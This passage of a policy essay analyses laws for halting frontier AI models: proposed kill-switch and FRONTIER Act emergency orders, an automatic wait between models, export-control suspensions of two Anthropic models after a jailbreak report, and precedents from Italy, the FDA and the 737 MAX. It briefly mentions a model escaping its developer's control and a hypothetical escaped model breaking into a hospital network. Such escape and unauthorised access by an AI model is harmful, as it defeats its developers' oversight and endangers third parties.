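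The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down, which section 8 assumes they can already do. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for one that ignores a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and an agent may have started programs on other people's computers, so it makes sense to build and test the switch before anyone needs it.

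In September, Senate negotiators were still working out how much power to give the government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to let the government block the release of certain models, which the company could challenge in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The power to block releases would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, but the duty of care might have made OpenAI's testing more cautious.

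EU law already includes a power to halt a model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can get access to the model's source code if necessary. Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

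The Commission can act under these articles without an imminent catastrophe. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can restrict a model whenever this is necessary and appropriate. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond first, except in urgent cases, and they can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that ignores a measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine.

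The Commission's power covers models on the EU market, and the Act mostly doesn't restrict a developer's use of a model purely for its own internal processes. The Commission can act against a risky product earlier than the Secretary of Commerce could, but it has much less power than the Secretary would over an unreleased model being used to help build the next one.

### An automatic wait between models

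Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build the next one. The wait would address that last danger without requiring anyone to determine that an emergency exists. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that only a much more capable model would trigger the wait, safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

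In his essay, Amodei rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The wait would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up the creation of its successor, while letting other work continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

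An emergency power takes effect only when an official acts, and the official needs evidence. The wait applies to every model that qualifies, including the safe ones, and ends unless an agency extends it. It doesn't depend on anyone's courage or judgement in a crisis, and nobody can use it to target a company they dislike. But it can't stop a model that turns out to be dangerous on day 91. It also restricts only one use, so a developer could still sell the model if no other rule prevented it.

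The effect on the pace of development depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose work on a successor takes 120 days with the newest model's help. During the wait, the developer relies on the older model and works at a fraction s of that speed. A wait of w days then delays the successor by

w × (1 − s)

| Speed during the wait, compared with using the newest model | Delay from 14 days | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
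|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 20% | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait slows development only a little when each model is a slightly better researcher than the last, and much more when a new model could do most of the research, as it should. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure compares AI help with none, so a developer that could still use an older model would probably work at more than half speed. If so, Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would delay its next model by less than a week, and a legal wait of 90 days would delay it by less than a month and a half.

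Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the voluntary version, and that the company decides which work counts as safety. A statute could fix the first problem by requiring developers to log how they use new models and letting embedded evaluators read the logs. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a tool that finds errors in training software can make the next model both safer and more capable.

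The law would also need to define its trigger carefully. If only a "much more capable" model starts the waiting period, a developer could train a series of slightly better models, each just below the threshold. It could also use saved copies of a model while training continued, unless the law covered those too. Amodei wants a statute because voluntary waits favour developers that refuse to take part. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

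A wait of two or three months before a new model began speeding up research could make an emergency power more useful. Evaluators would have that time to study the model, and if they found a serious danger, the Secretary could serve a provisional order before the wait ended.

### Abuse and due process

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to halt it. A president could threaten a company that had criticised him, or a Secretary could halt one developer's model to help another.

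The sponsors of section 8 did try to constrain those officials, with requirements that would discourage orders based on a weak case. The Secretary must give reasons in writing, disclose the evidence to the developer and report each order to four congressional committees within three days. Final orders must be public, apart from redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons.

A halt ordered before a hearing can be constitutional. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials close a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court relied on the prompt hearing that followed. But that law gave the government five days to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief, and an operator that lost could then go to court. Under section 8, a developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could wait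 30 days for an answer, and it still couldn't bring an ordinary court challenge until the Secretary issued a final order.

No court can normally review a provisional order before then. If the Secretary lets the order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, no court can ever review it in the ordinary way. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from the halted model would have lost about $6 billion in revenue by that point. The ban on repeat orders stops the Secretary from doing this again on the same facts, but a single order may be enough to ruin a product launch or frighten a smaller company into obedience.

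The bill allows constitutional claims only against section 8 itself or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. A company that thought the Secretary was punishing it for its political views would be challenging one particular order, so its claim might not qualify. American courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims entirely, so a judge might hear the case anyway. Congress could settle the matter by letting a court review any provisional order after, say, ten days, without automatically suspending the order.

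The rule that makes section 8 the only route is meant to stop officials from avoiding these procedures. If an agency halted a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. No other statute could authorise such a halt unless it expressly referred to section 8. If this had been law in June, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, the company could have asked a court to decide whether the government's real concern was a catastrophic risk.

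But the rule applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason for the halt. An official who cited ordinary security concerns or foreign policy could still use other laws, and the developer would have to prove that this was a pretext. An agency therefore has more freedom to act outside section 8 when it claims a less serious danger. The rule protects well against officials who are open about their reasons, but much less against those who aren't. Congress could strengthen it by covering any federal action that halts a model mainly because of what the model can do, however the government describes the risk.

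### Whether an order would come too late

Other critics fear that the power would rarely apply. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". By the time officials can prove that mass harm is about to happen, they may have only hours to prevent it.

The bill's wording may be broader than this suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe itself is not close. If a model on sale today could help an amateur build a biological weapon, that risk arguably already exists, even if nobody has tried.

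Courts usually follow a statute's definition, but they sometimes use a word's ordinary meaning when the definition is unclear. Most people would take "imminent" to mean that the harm itself was near. Since 2024, federal judges have also had to interpret ambiguous laws for themselves instead of deferring to the agency. A Secretary who relied on the broad reading might not learn until after a final order that the court preferred the narrow one. The choice is important enough for Congress to make explicitly, because the broad reading largely answers Fathom's objection but gives a hostile official more room for abuse.

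Other parts of section 8 do help with timing. An order can reach a model in training, before any customer has it, and a provisional order can take effect on the day the Secretary learns of the danger. But the Secretary has to learn of it first, and a licensed verifier would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent risk. An autonomous cyberattack could be over by then. Section 8 works better against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as weak safeguards against help with weapons, than against one that is over in hours. Against a fast danger, the developer's own monitoring and a working kill switch matter more.

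Information could also arrive late because a developer hides the problem or understates it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. Giving evaluators independent access reduces this danger, but smaller frontier developers would have no licensed verifier, so the Secretary would depend much more on what those developers chose to report.

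Amodei would let regulators act earlier. Under his fifth principle, as Diario TI describes it, they could block the training or deployment of a model that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Officials would have to establish only what the model could do and whether the safeguards had kept up, not predict a disaster. This seems a better basis for early action, but Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds, and METR's trouble in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it could be to apply them.

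The bill could also match the evidence it requires to the severity of the order. Suppose an order costs the developer and its customers C, and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have probability p and cause a loss of L. Judged by money alone, the order is worth issuing if

p × L > C

A complete halt costing $6 billion would be justified if the chance of a $1 trillion loss was above 0.6 per cent. It wouldn't be justified to prevent a $1 billion loss, even if that loss was certain. A narrow restriction costing $50 million, such as cutting off internet access during tests, would be justified if the chance of the same $1 billion loss was above 5 per cent. Counting deaths would lower all these thresholds, but a narrow order would still need much less evidence than a complete halt.

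Section 8 lets the Secretary issue a narrow order instead of a complete halt, but both require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could keep that test for a complete halt and let the Secretary impose a limited restriction for, say, 30 days on evidence of a serious gap in a developer's safeguards. The developer would be able to challenge the restriction in court immediately. The Secretary would then have a reason to act early and modestly, and a mistaken order would do the developer less harm.

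## What past halts show

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the most capable AI models off the market, even though Congress has not passed section 8 or anything like it. The government used export-control law, which regulates what American companies may send abroad. Italy used a privacy law to block ChatGPT in 2023. Drug and aviation regulators have been halting dangerous products for much longer, under laws written for that purpose.

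### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

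On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

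Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the real concern to be the jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards.

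The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to David Sacks, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. This is fairly strong evidence for Anthropic's view if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself. The government has described its own assessment only in general terms.

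The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Public access to Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

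### A halt under export law

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* limits the second power to the services of China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries.

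Neither power fitted the problem well. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access. Licensing was not a practical solution either, because Anthropic would have had to apply on behalf of a vast number of foreign users, and officials review applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial.

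It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules. The user receives answers, but the weights never leave the company's servers. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, by contrast, calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

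The export route's one advantage was speed. Both models were offline within hours, and if the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed, a slower procedure might have been dangerous. But Commerce was quick partly because it skipped steps that would have tested its case. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

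Six days into the suspension, four House members still had to ask Lutnick what the criteria were for lifting it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked what evidence he had, who would decide when to lift the order, and whether Anthropic had first been given a chance to fix the problem. Three of the four, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, put their names to bills on government power to halt AI the following month.

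Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The US Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts these decisions from the general law on public consultation and court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules let an affected company ask the Under Secretary to reconsider many of the bureau's actions. Even if those rules covered this letter, Kessler would have had to overrule his boss, who had signed it. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called a similar exemption in the predecessor law unnecessary and recommended repealing it.

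A company can still argue in court that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so officials may be able to use the same power again before any court has decided whether the first use was lawful.

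The threat of another letter may matter more than the first letter did. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June order. That process is not really voluntary if the official in charge of it can cut off a company's foreign customers in an evening. By the time he spoke, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

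The lack of published standards also made it hard to rule out a grudge as the motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. That ruling concerned a different department's decision and doesn't prove that Lutnick acted from the same motive. But a written finding, tested at a hearing, would have given him a way to show that he acted for other reasons.

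### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an emergency order against OpenAI on 31 March 2023. Eleven days earlier, a software fault had exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante used Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a privacy regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, gave inaccurate information about real people and did not check users' ages.

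OpenAI blocked Italian users and had 20 days to respond. It could have appealed to an Italian court but chose to negotiate. On 12 April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer correction or deletion of false information, and ask users' ages. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

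Privacy law suited this case better than export law suited the jailbreak, because the Garante was worried about the data itself. But the block did little about the main object of the complaint, because OpenAI had already trained its models on the data and the conditions for returning did not require retraining. Italians could also use a related OpenAI model through Microsoft's Bing during the block.

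Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the block as a natural experiment. They tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Their method subtracts any change that also happened elsewhere:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

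Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. The researchers also used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate how much Italians would have used Google search and Tor, a network that hides a user's location, without the block. They found that the block significantly increased the use of tools for getting around it. The data show that many people looked for a way around the block, but not what share of ChatGPT's Italian users found one.

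The 50 per cent drop is probably a poor guide to how disruptive a halt would be. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, examined more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies cover a month in early 2023, when few companies had built their work around such tools, so a sudden halt now would disrupt far more.

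### Drug trials and the Boeing 737 MAX

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The agency can also impose a hold during the trial. It may do so if the drug would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the researchers are unqualified, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

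The last of these grounds puts much of the burden of proof on the company. The FDA doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous if nobody can tell whether it is safe. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, missing information would weaken the government's case.

A hold has no time limit, but the FDA follows a clear procedure. Unless patients face an immediate and serious danger, it tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing one. It must explain a hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to decide whether the trial may resume. The agency can also stop only part of a trial, or let patients who depend on the drug keep taking it. A similar exception in June would have let the organisations using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure keep using it, instead of waiting two weeks to get it back.

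Aviation law also lets officials act before they know the cause of a problem. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and European regulators followed. The FAA waited until 13 March, when wreckage and satellite data suggested the two crashed flights had behaved alike. Its emergency order cited only "the possibility of a shared cause".

The grounding lasted 20 months. The order had no end date and did not list what Boeing had to fix, because nobody yet knew. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020 and required airlines to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test each plane's sensors and retrain pilots before flying passengers again.

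### What the four halts have in common

| Halt | What prompted it | What the authority had to show | Length | When the company learned the conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Report of a jailbreak | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | 18 days | During private talks |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak and wider privacy concerns | Apparent breaches of privacy law | 28 days | After 12 days |
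| Clinical hold | A risky or poorly documented trial | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it | No limit | Within 30 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Second crash | An emergency, with a possible shared cause | 20 months | During the investigation |

Both AI halts ended in less than the 30 days a developer could wait for a hearing decision under section 8. If future halts are equally short, most companies will settle with the government before that decision. An early court review would therefore protect a developer better than a thorough one after six weeks.

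An authority that gets its own information can act without waiting for an accident or a tip from another company. The FDA is the best informed of the four, because companies must report any serious and unexpected reaction to a trial drug within 15 days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. Commerce had CAISI, its testing centre, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Yet officials reversed course within days, apparently because of what Amazon's researchers had found. The earlier tests may still have been careful, because no test can try every jailbreak. A regulator therefore also needs a channel for reports that arrive after release and an agreed way to rank them.

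Regulators can have the information they need and still not act on it. In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The people on the Ethiopian flight might have lived if a law had required officials to act, or to explain publicly why they had not, once an estimate passed a set level.

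On the first day of a halt, regulators can't always state the full conditions for resuming, as the 737 MAX grounding shows. They can still say what evidence they want and who will judge it, and they can publish the rest when they know it, as the Garante did. In June, officials and one company worked out the conditions in almost daily meetings. Other developers could learn little from the result about how secure their own models had to be.

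All of these halts hurt the companies' customers as well as the companies. Boeing estimated in early 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, and airlines had to cancel thousands of flights. OpenAI refunded its Italian subscribers, and programmers had to find other tools. In June much of the burden fell on customers who had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to search their systems for software that called the models automatically, and to check which foreign employees could reach them. Longer notice would have spared customers some of this disruption in a case that was not an emergency, and so would an order limited to cybersecurity tasks.

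The halts differed most in how much danger they removed. Grounding the 737 MAX prevented any crashes with passengers aboard, and the new software corrected the fault. The June suspension led Anthropic to block one jailbreak, but the company says it expects others. The suspension may also have achieved little while it lasted, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. If nine in ten people who wanted such help could get it from another model, halting Fable would have stopped at most one in ten of them, while every legitimate user lost access. To reduce that kind of risk, a regulator has to check the competing models too, but Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to them.

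### Where the comparison with planes and drugs fails

Copies of an AI model share their faults, as 737 MAX planes did, so officials who find a serious fault have good reason to stop every copy.

But planes are easier to track than model weights. When the FAA acted, airlines worldwide had fewer than 400 of the affected planes, all registered and too big to hide. Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few disks, and the copy works as well as the original. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is right about published or stolen weights. It is less convincing for a model like Fable, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours.

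A halt on public access also leaves the developer able to use the model internally, including to build its successor. By contrast, a grounded plane or a withheld drug is of little use to the company that owns it. The June order barely addressed this. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, but the company's American staff could lawfully have kept using them for any purpose, including research on more capable models. If the danger had been a model that escaped its developer's control, as in the Hugging Face breach a month later, an order based on nationality would have left it running.

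Officials can't forbid all internal use either. Boeing needed test flights to prove that its repair worked, and Anthropic needed to run Fable to train and check the new classifier. Rozenshtein warned that export controls could keep foreign researchers from working on the problems the government wanted fixed. A halt order should therefore permit repair work and forbid all other use. The FAA could have its own pilots test a repaired plane and could see any other flight on radar. To enforce the same distinction inside an AI company, officials would need usage logs and embedded evaluators to read them.

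## Whether one state or one country can impose the rules

Howard Lutnick's letter in June 2026 took Fable 5 offline worldwide because Anthropic is based in San Francisco and must obey American law. The same letter to a developer in Hangzhou would have had very little effect. A government can enforce its rules against a company that has staff, property or customers in its territory, but it has little power over anyone else.

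### How far each government's law reaches

An American state can regulate the developers based there, and usually the products that outsiders sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pigs came from other states. A state can't favour its own companies, and courts may strike down a law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits local people. So New York can probably set safety rules for a Californian developer whose models New Yorkers use.

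Enforcing such rules well is harder. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. Illinois's audit law doesn't explicitly let any agency write detailed rules for the audits, so auditors will have to work from phrases such as "demonstrated competence".

The FRONTIER Act would cover any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which includes a foreign company with American customers. An American developer couldn't avoid its duties by training its models overseas, because the duties apply to the company wherever its computers are. The Commerce Department would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American assets, but it could cut the developer off from American customers. In 2024 the department used its rules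 on technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that dislikes the rules can keep its models off that market. When Meta published its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, it did not license the image-processing versions to people and companies based in the EU.

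None of these laws reaches a model that a foreign company trains, uses and keeps abroad.

### What section 9 would stop states from doing

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Section 9 of the July text, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks;
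- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

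The word "new" may defeat that purpose. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so the state could argue that the law's obligations are not new and therefore survive. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a court would give more weight to the statute's wording.

If the clause does cover existing laws, it would create a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, California could immediately lose the power to enforce its own requirement, and the federal one might not apply until April 2028. The drafters could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

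The bill's limit on state incident-reporting rules is also broader than the federal duty that would replace them. It covers incidents involving any AI model, but only frontier developers would have to report incidents to the federal government. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations escaped its developer's control and broke into a hospital's network, the bill would not require a report, and no state could require one specifically from AI developers. General laws on data breaches might still apply if the model had exposed patients' records.

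States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the same fines as the US Attorney General. For breaches of the verification rules, however, a federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violations. The state could resume its lawsuit only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

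Halting a model is not among the three areas, and section 8 restricts only federal officials. A state could therefore try to give its attorney general the power to block a dangerous model within its borders. The developer would probably argue that this interferes with the federal procedure, and the bill doesn't settle the question.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan made the argument together in June, before they disagreed over the revision. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they wrote that protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code, because the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50.

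Bullock adds that only the federal government has the staff and experience to run a complicated technical programme. His best example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that gives a cursory description of its safety practices. California has no realistic way to demand more, but a federal agency with power to set minimum standards could.

Industry's argument is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about faster AI adoption. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover many subjects, from chatbots to hiring. The three main frontier safety laws have nearly identical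 transparency rules, according to Bullock, so the cost of complying with all of them should be small for now. It would grow if states began requiring different audits.

### The case that a weak federal law would void stronger ones

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose preemption in the June discussion draft, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the Office of Senator Michael Moore, names Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, as leaders of the effort.

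The legislators objected that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with federal ones. Their examples were laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws against discrimination in hiring and housing, according to *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 130 organisations made a similar argument in a letter quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026): "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it."

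The July bill met much of this objection by limiting preemption to three areas in which it also created federal duties, which is roughly the exchange Bullock had said he would accept. For example, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data, among the laws the June draft would override. AB 2013 would probably survive the July text because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit. If Congress never updated the federal rules, or a hostile administration declined to enforce them, states could never fill the gap in those three areas.

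The current administration gives states a reason to worry about this, because it has opposed state rules without offering binding federal ones. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, Broadband Breakfast reports, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later signed the letter from the 203 legislators, and in June he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

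Trump has also tried to override state laws by executive order. His order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler's argument is strong, because an executive order can't void a valid state law unless Congress has provided for it. Congress has shown little support for banning state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

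### The November revision

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace section 9 with "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

A federal floor answers the states' main objection, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective, and HB 286 shows how difficult that could be. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, at 15 days instead of 72 hours. But it also gave whistleblowers a right to sue and required large developers with popular chatbots to publish a child protection plan. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might uphold HB 286 or strike it all down. If the court compared them provision by provision, the federal deadline would replace the state one and the other provisions could stay.

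Comparing state and federal rules duty by duty seems better, because a state couldn't save a weak rule by passing it alongside a strong one. But this could leave developers with up to 50 sets of additions to the federal rules, the patchwork the industry wants to avoid. Congress could reduce the burden by letting a developer file one report that satisfied every state, with extra pages where a state required more.

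### The objection that China would take the lead

AP reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he regards as critical for global competition. In March the White House warned that conflicting state laws would damage America's "ability to lead in the global AI race" (quoted in Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). In its legislative framework that month, it asked Congress to stop states from acting against a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). Amodei argues against a complete stop partly because of the same concern about global competition.

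The concern is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than others. The FRONTIER Act's audits and assessments take money and staff time but don't delay releases. A halt order against one developer leaves the others working, so the country would lose at most that developer's lead over the next American one. A licence for every release, or a compulsory wait, would slow all the leading American developers.

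How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed closed ones by about four months. In January it had estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two figures measure different gaps, although many of the best open models are Chinese. Both cover only publicly available models, so an American company with a much better unreleased model is further ahead than these figures indicate.

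By the earlier formula, Amodei's longest wait (w = 90 days) would delay an American developer's next model by w × (1 − s), where s is its speed during the wait compared with normal. Foreign followers may slow down too, if part of their progress comes from copying the leader. If d is that part, the lead shrinks by

w × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

| Assumptions | Lead lost | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
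|---|---|---|---|
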